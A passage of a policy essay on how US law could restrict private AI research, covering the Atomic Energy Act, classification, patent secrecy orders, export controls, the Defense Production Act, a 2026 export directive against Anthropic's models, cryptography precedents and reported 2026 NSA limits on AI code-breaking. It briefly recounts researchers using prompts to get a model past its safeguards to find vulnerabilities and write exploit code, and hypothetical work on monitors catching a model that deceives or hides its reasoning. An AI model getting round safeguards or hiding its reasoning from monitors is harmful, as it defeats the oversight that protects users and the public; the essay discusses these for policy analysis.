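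Prosecutors would have to show that the developer had reason to believe the information would injure the United States or help another country. A company could reply that it had never seen the answer and had tried to prevent it. But Warren inferred this knowledge largely from the harm he thought the article would do. AI companies have also publicly warned that their models might create nuclear risks, as Zhang and Henderson point out, and a prosecutor could quote those warnings.

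Zhang and Henderson distinguish closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company can filter a closed model's answers, so perhaps only the forbidden outputs would be secret. If users could extract bomb designs from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there, and the company could not recall them after release.

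Developers have difficulty knowing exactly what is secret, because an exact description would itself be secret. Companies have therefore asked the government for help. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes an early round of joint testing. Anthropic later worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that distinguishes harmless conversations about nuclear topics from worrying ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was 96% accurate.

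This use of the Act covers only nuclear information. A paper on how to train a more capable chatbot contains no data on atomic weapons or nuclear material, so it would not be secret under any reading of the current definition.

### Could Congress write an AI version?

Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has authority to classify private AI research in general. Because AI matters so much to the economy, courts would require clear permission from Congress before letting an agency do so. Congress could grant that permission, but the law would have to comply with the First Amendment.

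Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They base this partly on a 1990s case about encryption software. A ban on publishing an algorithm would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In the *Progressive* case, officials could point to the destruction hydrogen bombs cause. Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

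The government's evidence is stronger now, because unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic have found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Those findings would help the government argue for keeping the weaknesses secret. It would have a harder time persuading a judge that a general paper on training methods would cause immediate harm, since someone would still have to build a model with the method and then misuse it. War would help the government, because the Supreme Court described its exception in terms of a nation at war, and judges might be slower to question the military.

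Congress would also have to define the subject. Suppose it considered a law covering "all data concerning" advanced AI and tested the wording on three items:

- A university team publishes a training method that produces an equally capable model with half the computing power. The team has tried it only on small models.
- A safety group publishes an interpretability paper, which explains what happens inside a model. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that appears when a frontier model is about to deceive its user.
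- A company holds the weights of a new frontier model.

A government trying to stop rivals from catching up would want to classify training methods and model weights, but it would have much less reason to classify interpretability papers.

| Definition of the secret subject | Training-method paper | Interpretability paper | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Not covered | Covered by mistake | Covered |
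| Models that pass a dangerous score on a test | Not covered | Covered by mistake | Covered, but only after testing |
| Algorithms that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Covered | Usually not covered | Not covered |

A limit on computing power is the easiest definition to apply because a developer can count the calculations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people, would put training runs above 10²² calculations under oversight and prohibit those above 10²⁴. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, could reach the lower limit in about a week but would take two years to reach the higher one.

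If Congress used the higher limit to define secret data, the interpretability paper would be secret because it concerns a model above the limit, but the training-method paper would not be, because the team used small models. Each time someone published such a method, other developers could build stronger models without crossing the limit, and the definition would leave out more of them. It would also cover older models whose weights people have already downloaded, unless officials removed them from the category.

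The law could instead classify models by measured capability, covering any model that scored above a certain level on a government test, such as a test of how much it helps a novice make a biological weapon. This comes closest to the actual danger. But a score does not exist until someone runs the test, so the weights could not be secret from birth. The government would need an official to choose the tests and judge the results, much as it does in ordinary classification. A developer might also postpone testing, or a model might pass the limit later when users gave it better tools.

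The training-method paper would again not be secret, because a method has no score until someone builds a model with it. The interpretability paper would be secret if the model it examined had passed the test, and so would an outside auditor's report on how that model behaved. Officials would also have to keep changing the tests as models improved. Mark and Scher calculate that, without an exemption, getting approval to send AI companies a new set of questions could take up to 208 days.

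The draft treaty also restricts research by subject, citing the 1946 Act as a precedent. Its list includes training methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing power needed to build it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, is exempt if it does not advance general abilities. The treaty aims to stop the listed research everywhere, whereas a wartime law might let approved laboratories continue it in secret, but both would need a similar list.

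This definition would cover the training-method paper and would normally leave the interpretability paper alone. It would not cover the weights, which are a product of research rather than a method, so the draft relies on separate limits for training. The definition's main weakness is that researchers often cannot tell how important a method will be. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation, which a reviewer could reasonably have treated as work on a specific application. An interpretability paper could also fall under the definition if understanding why a model made mistakes showed engineers how to train a better one. The draft would set up a body to interpret and revise the categories, so officials would still decide the hard cases.

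The choice of definition would affect safety and capabilities research differently. Laws based on computing power or test scores would hide safety findings about the strongest models while allowing anyone to publish a training method developed on small ones. A law based on the type of algorithm would do roughly the opposite. An AI secrecy law could therefore protect most safety publication, although officials who mainly feared theft would probably want it to cover the models as well as the methods.

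### Is AI enough like nuclear weapons?

American officials often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024. The following February, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks such comparisons often mislead, though she agrees that AI and nuclear weapons both put great power in the hands of a few people.

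Supporters of a secrecy law can point out that a released model, like a published bomb design, cannot be recalled. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science, and the chip comparison is fairly sound. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in them, so governments could monitor the supply much as they monitor uranium. Supporters can also argue that nuclear secrecy has worked, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and no terrorist group is confirmed to have had one.

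It is unclear how much of that success came from secrecy. A country that knows how to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and easier to monitor than ideas. Warren relied on the same fact when he said nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. By contrast, AI researchers can test many new methods on ordinary rented computers and share the results instantly.

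The law also had far fewer people to control in 1946. Congress was making the production of fissionable material a government monopoly, and most people who knew the remaining secrets had worked for the government. AI development, by contrast, is led by private companies. The draft treaty estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of the field. If AI methods were secret from birth, many of those people could hold secrets without knowing it.

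Gibbons also cites the argument that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. Hospitals and schools, for example, use AI models every day. Secrecy about general AI methods would therefore deprive the public of more benefits than secrecy about bomb design.

The comparison is strongest for model weights. Anyone who steals a bomb design must still obtain the material and build the weapon, but anyone who steals a frontier model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. This is a good reason to guard the weights of dangerous models closely, but a much weaker reason to make every paper about training or understanding those models secret.

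## Which existing laws could reach private AI research

Congress has not passed an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act, so in a war today, officials would have to control private AI research with laws written for other purposes. That act would help them only where a model held or produced Restricted Data. The second premise, that legal means exist to reach private AI research, therefore depends on five other instruments: the executive order on classification, government contracts, the Invention Secrecy Act, export controls and the Defense Production Act. Most of these apply only after a company has, for example, taken federal money, filed for a patent or hired a foreign engineer.

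### Classification and contracts

No president has replaced Executive Order 13526. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) still described it as the source of the classification rules, in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

The main obstacle to using the order against a private laboratory is its ownership-or-control test, which a company's paper about a model it trained with its own money does not meet. An official could not gain control of the paper by declaring it important, because the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information.

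The order's limit on classifying basic science is weaker because it protects only research "not clearly related to the national security", as reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, and officials decide which research is clearly related. After the cryptographic findings of 2026, an official could easily argue that research on AI models' abilities is related to national security.

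The order can apply to what the government learns about a private model. If the NSA tests an unreleased model and writes up the results, it can classify its report immediately, while the company can still publish its own tests. But if the agency lends the company classified test questions, any paper that reveals them must carry the same marking. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging. Joint safety testing is therefore one of the easiest ways for a private laboratory to become subject to secrecy rules.

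The order's text does not change in wartime. A president could quickly sign a broader order, but would still need legal authority over people who had never agreed to keep government secrets. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. A president who tried to classify private AI research by executive order would face the same objection, as well as a First Amendment challenge.

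The government has clearer authority over research that a company does under a government contract. Whatever the company produces under the contract counts as produced for the government, so officials can classify it. A standard Defense Department clause also forbids a contractor to release unclassified information about the contract without an official's written approval, unless the information is already public or an official has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a similar promise, a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review, although the government did not claim that his book contained classified information.

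The government may penalize a company that refuses its terms. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how officials used its models. The firm also says the government has proposed contract terms that would let it use the AI tools it buys without restriction. But a contract covers only the work it describes, so a laboratory that adapted one model for the Army could keep publishing research about its others.

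### The Invention Secrecy Act

Congress first authorized secrecy orders on patent applications in the First World War and revived them in the Second. According to Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), Congress made the power permanent in 1951, when the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan that would have ended the wartime orders and exposed the inventions. The reasoning was that "inventions useful in war are made and developed during times of peace".

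The Act sets a lower standard for secrecy orders on inventions in which the government has a property interest. The head of the interested agency need only believe that publication "might" harm national security. For a private invention, the Commissioner of Patents first shows the application to the defense agencies, and one of them must conclude that publication "would be detrimental to the national security". The owner can appeal an order to the Secretary of Commerce, but may not know why the agency objected to publication.

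Patent office staff screen applications against a classified list of sensitive subjects. The latest version that the public can read in full dates from 1971 and, Nestor notes, includes solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats. An AI company cannot check whether training methods are on the current list.

Anyone who knowingly breaks a secrecy order can go to prison for up to two years, according to the text of the Act in the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. Inventors can claim compensation, but a 1980 congressional report called that right "more illusory than real". Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over a secrecy order and settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation's *Invention Secrecy*.

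Secrecy orders also vary in severity. The Federation of American Scientists' table lists 145 new orders in fiscal 2024 of the type that restricts exports and 94 of the type for classified material. None of that year's new orders applied to a private inventor, compared with 25 the year before. A speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion of the program, said that 6,543 orders were in force in fiscal 2025 and that 18 new ones applied to private inventors.

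In peacetime a secrecy order lapses after a year unless the agency determines that the national interest still requires it. The clause that keeps orders in force through a war or declared national emergency removes that yearly check, and presidents often declare emergencies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Executive Order 13873 declared one over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information technology. Read literally, the clause might already cover orders issued today, but agencies can still ask the Commissioner to lift an order at any time, and had 40 lifted in fiscal 2024.

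The war clause makes secrecy orders last longer but does not extend them to more research. An order requires a patent application, so AI researchers can avoid one by publishing their work or keeping a method as a trade secret. They can also publish first and apply afterward, because American law gives inventors a year to file after disclosing their own work. Nestor argues that Congress weakened secrecy orders when it widened such exceptions in a reform that took effect in 2013. Engineers around the world might read about a new training method before a patent examiner sees the application.

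### Export controls

Export controls apply to private research even when no contract or patent is involved. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

The deemed-export rule applies these controls inside American laboratories. Showing controlled source code to a foreign employee counts as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so showing it to a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco is an export to Canada.

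The rules also exclude published information, so a company that has posted a safety method online can discuss it with any employee. If the method is private and counts as controlled technology, the company may need a license for the same conversation.

It is less clear how the controls apply to AI models. According to Harvard Law Review, a rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have added certain model weights to the control list, but the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025. Officials can still require a license for a particular export without publishing a rule, by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter. The Bureau had used such letters to limit Nvidia's chip sales to China before it used one on an AI model in June 2026.

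### The directive of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found that certain prompts could get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names the Amazon report as the source of the government's concern.

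At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license to give any foreign person anywhere access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which followed a Bloomberg report. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

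The order barred Anthropic from serving even one foreign user without a license. Because the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, within hours. It left its older models running.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. Its staff found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model they tested could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon paper and agreed that it did not show a real bypass of the safeguards. She described the prompts as the kind defenders need (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*).

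The government reversed the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without a license. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that this exemption covered named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the controls. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and customers regained access on July 1.

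The June 26 letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When the controls ended, Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to certain new models and a large allocation of computing power. It also promised to show them its reports on malicious use of its models before publishing them, though no statute entitled officials to demand this.

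#### Was it lawful?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter rested on two provisions. The first, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows the Bureau to require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' capabilities gave such a risk some factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using this second provision against all foreigners worldwide.

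The harder question for the government is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but never the weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Members of Congress have since proposed the Remote Access Security Act to give the Bureau power to control remote access, which suggests that it does not already have it.

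The government could answer that repeated access does transfer technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. That reasoning would not exempt a model's weights, because anyone who has the weights and the model's design has the whole working model. Giving both to a foreign employee is therefore probably a release of technology.

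On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking what his legal basis was and whether the department had followed the Act's process of interagency review and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

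Anthropic never challenged the directive in court, so the episode is poor evidence that the government's reading of the law was right. Anthropic thought the controls were unjustified but complied within hours, and they lasted 18 days, which suggests that the legal question mattered little in the short run. In wartime, officials could keep such an order in place for longer, and judges would probably hesitate to lift it.

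The directive did not, however, stop anyone from publishing research. Anthropic publicly criticized the government on the day the letter arrived and later described the Amazon technique and its own tests. The immediate danger to safety work came from the rule on foreign staff, because foreign researchers cannot study a model they are not allowed to use. The directive may also do harm more slowly. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might respond by keeping more models in-house and telling the government less about vulnerabilities.

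A president who wanted a stronger legal basis could declare an emergency and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most American sanctions. The act covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the Treasury has already used it to bar some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has forbidden presidents to use it against "informational materials". That exception clearly protects an ordinary published paper, and Legion argued that it also protects Fable's answers.

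### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the President require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so he does not need a war or a declared emergency to use it. Most of its powers have an expiry date, which Congress has repeatedly extended.

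The Defense Production Act lets officials demand goods, services and information, but it does not let them stop a company from publishing. President Biden used the Act in October 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. While the order was in force, companies could still publish anything they had reported, because the Act's confidentiality rule binds the officials who receive the information, not the company that supplies it.

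Officials might use the Act to impose secrecy indirectly, by requiring a laboratory to accept a contract and then classifying what it produced under that contract. But under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may refuse a priority order for something it does not supply or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. It has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order, depending on the order's rating. A developer that sells access to a chatbot would find it hard to refuse to serve the Army first, but it could reasonably argue that it had never sold secret research or copies of its weights. No court has decided whether the Act could compel a developer to provide those.

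The Defense Production Act's power to compel contracts excludes contracts of employment. The President could use the Act to order a company to deliver a service, but not to make a particular researcher stay and build it.

### Four cases in wartime

Suppose the United States is at war, and a company that has never taken federal money has trained a new frontier model. Officials want to stop four things from spreading:

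- A safety paper, ready to post online, explains how the company trained a monitor to catch the model hiding its reasoning.
- The model's weights are on the company's own servers.
- An evaluation report by a private outside auditor shows that the model can break into hospital networks.
- A Canadian safety researcher on a work visa helped to write the paper and knows how the model works.

| Instrument | Safety paper | Model weights | Evaluation report | Canadian researcher |
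|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | No, unless it reveals classified information | No | Only if an agency produced or commissioned it, or it reveals classified information | Can keep her out of classified work, but not out of the company's own |
| Government contract | Only if the company signs one that covers the work | Only if the contract covers them | Only if the auditor or company signs one that covers it | Can keep her off the contract |
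| Invention Secrecy Act | Only if someone files for a patent on the method | No, since a patent protects an invention and not a file of numbers | No | Must keep quiet about an invention if she knows of an order |
| Export controls | No, once published | Probably, for transfers abroad or to foreign staff | Perhaps, for unpublished technical details | Yes, for controlled technology |
| Defense Production Act | Can perhaps demand a copy, but cannot stop publication | Can perhaps compel services or delivery | Can perhaps demand the results, but cannot stop publication | No |

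Research papers are the hardest to stop. A company that took no federal money and did not apply for a patent could publish a paper during a war, and to stop it officials would have to ask a judge for a prior restraint that no statute authorizes. Existing law reaches model weights more easily, but mainly through controls on sharing them with foreigners, so an American company could still give a copy to an American university.

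If an auditor worked for a federal agency, officials could classify the findings immediately. A private auditor could publish them, though she might need a license to share unpublished details with a foreign colleague. A company that wanted outside scrutiny to stay public would therefore have reason to prefer private auditors to government ones.

Existing law could reach the Canadian researcher most easily. A single letter could end her access to the model within hours, whether she worked on safety or on making the model more capable. The company could apply for a license or move her to other work, but the paper might remain unfinished while the company waited for the license.

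### What would need a new statute

Officials could tighten some controls without Congress. The Commerce Department could write a regulation adding frontier model weights to the control list, as the Biden administration tried to do. But a rule based on foreign access cannot produce a secret program of the Manhattan Project kind. The government would need a new statute to do any of the following to a company that refused to cooperate:

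- forbid it to publish privately funded research;
- make its methods or weights secret from American citizens;
- require its staff to hold security clearances;
- stop a private auditor from reporting what she found.

Congress would probably also have to act before the government could safely rely on controls over remote access. Existing law therefore reaches foreign staff and probably the transfer of weights to foreigners, but it mostly does not reach papers unless the laboratory agrees to keep them secret. The agreements of 2026 suggest that many laboratories would agree.

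Even a new statute might not survive in court. Thorlin argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and advises lawmakers to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system in case they are. Judges faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software.

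## Cryptography: restricting a branch of mathematics

The export licenses of the 1990s were part of a longer struggle over cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes. Cryptography is the closest precedent for controlling AI research because it is also mathematics that people turn into software, and private researchers do much of it without government money. Until the 1970s, the NSA and its foreign counterparts did most of the advanced work in secret. Then banks and computer companies began to need their own codes, and university researchers took up the subject.

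### The Davida order and the voluntary review

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a tapped line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built RSA, a practical system that still protects much internet traffic. British government mathematicians had worked out essentially the same methods by 1974 and kept them secret until 1997. This secrecy delayed public knowledge of the methods by only a few years, because the academics discovered them independently.

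In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its members might break export law by presenting cryptographic work at international meetings. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman to present two papers himself at a conference that October rather than have his students present them, because the university could defend a professor more easily.

George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and in April 1978 received an order under the Invention Secrecy Act. He faced prison if he discussed his invention. His chancellor protested publicly, newspapers took up the story, and the government lifted the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later blamed the order on a bureaucratic mistake. Also in the spring of 1978, four inventors in Seattle received an order for a voice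 scrambler they had developed privately, and the government did not lift it until October.

Inman then tried to reach an agreement with the universities. He argued in public that open research could teach foreign governments to protect their messages better and to attack American ones. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members included Davida and Hellman. In February 1981 the group proposed a voluntary review, which would work as follows:

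- Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication.
- The agency would ask for any changes it wanted and explain them as far as secrecy allowed.
- Authors who disagreed could turn to a committee of five. The NSA's director would name two members, and the President's science adviser would choose three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences.
- Authors could publish anyway, whatever the agency or the committee advised.

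Davida alone dissented. He thought the review would discourage research and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

The scheme resembled Gregory Breit's wartime committee on fission papers but never had the same support. Physicists in 1940 feared a German bomb and trusted the colleagues who read their papers. Cryptographers in 1981 were working in peacetime, and the agency reviewing their papers had an interest in other people's codes staying weak. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, that described new ciphers. Copies had already gone to outside readers, and the programmer John Gilmore posted the paper on the internet.

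Secrecy orders were no more reliable. In January 1987 three Israeli researchers, including Shamir, received one covering a method of proving identity that they had already described in lectures in several countries. The Army had requested the order, and the government withdrew it within days, reportedly after the NSA intervened.

### Export licenses and *Bernstein*

Export controls had the force of law, which gave officials more power. Until late 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies could generally export only versions with short, weak keys. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, spent about three years under criminal investigation after copies spread abroad, though prosecutors never charged him. The rules exempted printed books, so volunteers in Europe legally scanned PGP's printed source code and rebuilt the program.

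In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish a short encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it, since a computer could run the program for someone who didn't understand it. Bernstein answered that cryptographers write source code to explain methods to each other, much as mathematicians write equations.

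The trial judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, two to one, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that courts could not meaningfully review their decisions. It did not hold that all software is speech, and the dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool.

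That September the full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government loosened the rules, the court sent the case back, and no binding ruling on the rules ever followed. The government retreated before a higher court could settle the question, as it had with the hydrogen bomb article. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left room to regulate what the code does.

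Someone in Bernstein's position today who wanted to publish an AI training program would therefore have a good argument but no Supreme Court decision to support it.

The export controls eventually failed, but they lasted through most of the 1990s, while the web was growing, and they harmed security even after they ended. Browsers and websites still supported the weakened export keys long after anyone needed them. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many of these browsers and sites into using the keys and then break the encryption.

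### Flaws that insiders kept to themselves

In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards chose an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, for protecting unclassified government data. The NSA helped evaluate it. The final version had a 56-bit key, which many academics thought too short, and IBM and the government would not explain how they had chosen the tables that scrambled the data. Some critics suspected that the tables contained a backdoor.

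In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. Some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. The technique broke several ciphers but worked poorly on DES, where the best version needed about 140 trillion chosen messages. Small changes to DES's substitution tables made it far easier to break.

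Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known of the technique by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept quiet, because publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed a powerful method of attack and reduced the United States' lead.

Secrecy kept differential cryptanalysis from the public for about 16 years. This did not harm users of DES, because its designers had protected the cipher against the method. But engineers in Japan who did not know about it published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, which was easily broken. Critics of DES also spent years suspecting its tables, which turned out to be sound.

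Diffie and Hellman were right that the DES key was too short. In 1977 they estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could try every key in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. According to the NSA's internal history, the agency had pressed IBM for an even shorter key of 48 bits. The people who knew most about DES therefore strengthened it against a secret attack but weakened it against the simple method of trying every key, which few organizations besides the NSA could then afford.

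The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, was meant to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen with legal authorization. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. With each call, the chip sent a block of data containing that call's key in encrypted form, which the agencies could decrypt by combining their halves. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the block passed a check. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was classified, but the government let five outside cryptographers examine it, and in July 1993 they reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack.

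Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories studied how the parts of the Clipper system worked together, rather than its cipher. Each message carried a block of data that gave police access, and the system verified it with a checksum of only 16 bits, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. With a prototype card that used the same system, he could find a false block that passed in about 42 minutes on average. A sender who used one had strong encryption that the police could not open. The delay ruled out the method for live phone calls but not for stored messages.

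Blaze published the flaw in 1994 in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. Few people outside government ever bought the phones. The five reviewers were right about the cipher, which officials had shown them first, but the weakness was elsewhere. Blaze was able to find it without a clearance because he had a working device and could choose what to test.

### The pause of 2026

By 2026 AI models were finding such flaws. In late July Anthropic openly published two results from its Claude Mythos model, which Green (2026) described in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*. One was an attack on the HAWK digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES.

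VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, that they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Anthropic's work on AI-powered cryptography had been in a holding pattern since October, and Google brought its own to a near standstill in November, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Geo News' fuller copy of the Reuters report on the pauses. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's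 AI on problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet". It also cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the agency.

On December 2 the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist quantum computers, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The NSA and two other offices said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value during the week, according to Wheatley's *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (2026).

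Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA had drafted and shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit how far their commercial customers could use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers.

Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. They would go further than the 1981 review, which covered finished papers and left the decision to publish with the author, because a clearance rule would determine who could do the research at all. Nobody has described an independent committee to which a researcher could appeal.

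#### What is confirmed

Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed the discoveries. In their joint statement of December 5, they said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and that post-quantum standards do not share them. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used ciphers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid.

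The evidence for the pause is weaker. The companies' statement did not mention one. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the statement. But according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information, The New York Times, Axios and Reuters all reported a halt within about a week. Reports from four outlets make the story credible, although the outlets may share sources. Axios could not tell whether every company had complied, while Reuters' sources named all three.

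The account of the draft rules comes from two unnamed Reuters sources. VandeHei, who named nobody, is the source of the claim that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come closest to confirming the arrangement on the record. He said on a podcast that the government was right to take over the decision of who sees such findings and when.

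#### The lattice papers

Anthropic handled another set of discoveries in almost the opposite way. On November 30 it published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie the main post-quantum codes. One described a quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematical foundations of two new standards. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that the company had shared the findings privately with several cryptographers that month. When the papers came out, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of respected cryptographers, published its own assessment, which found no practical break.

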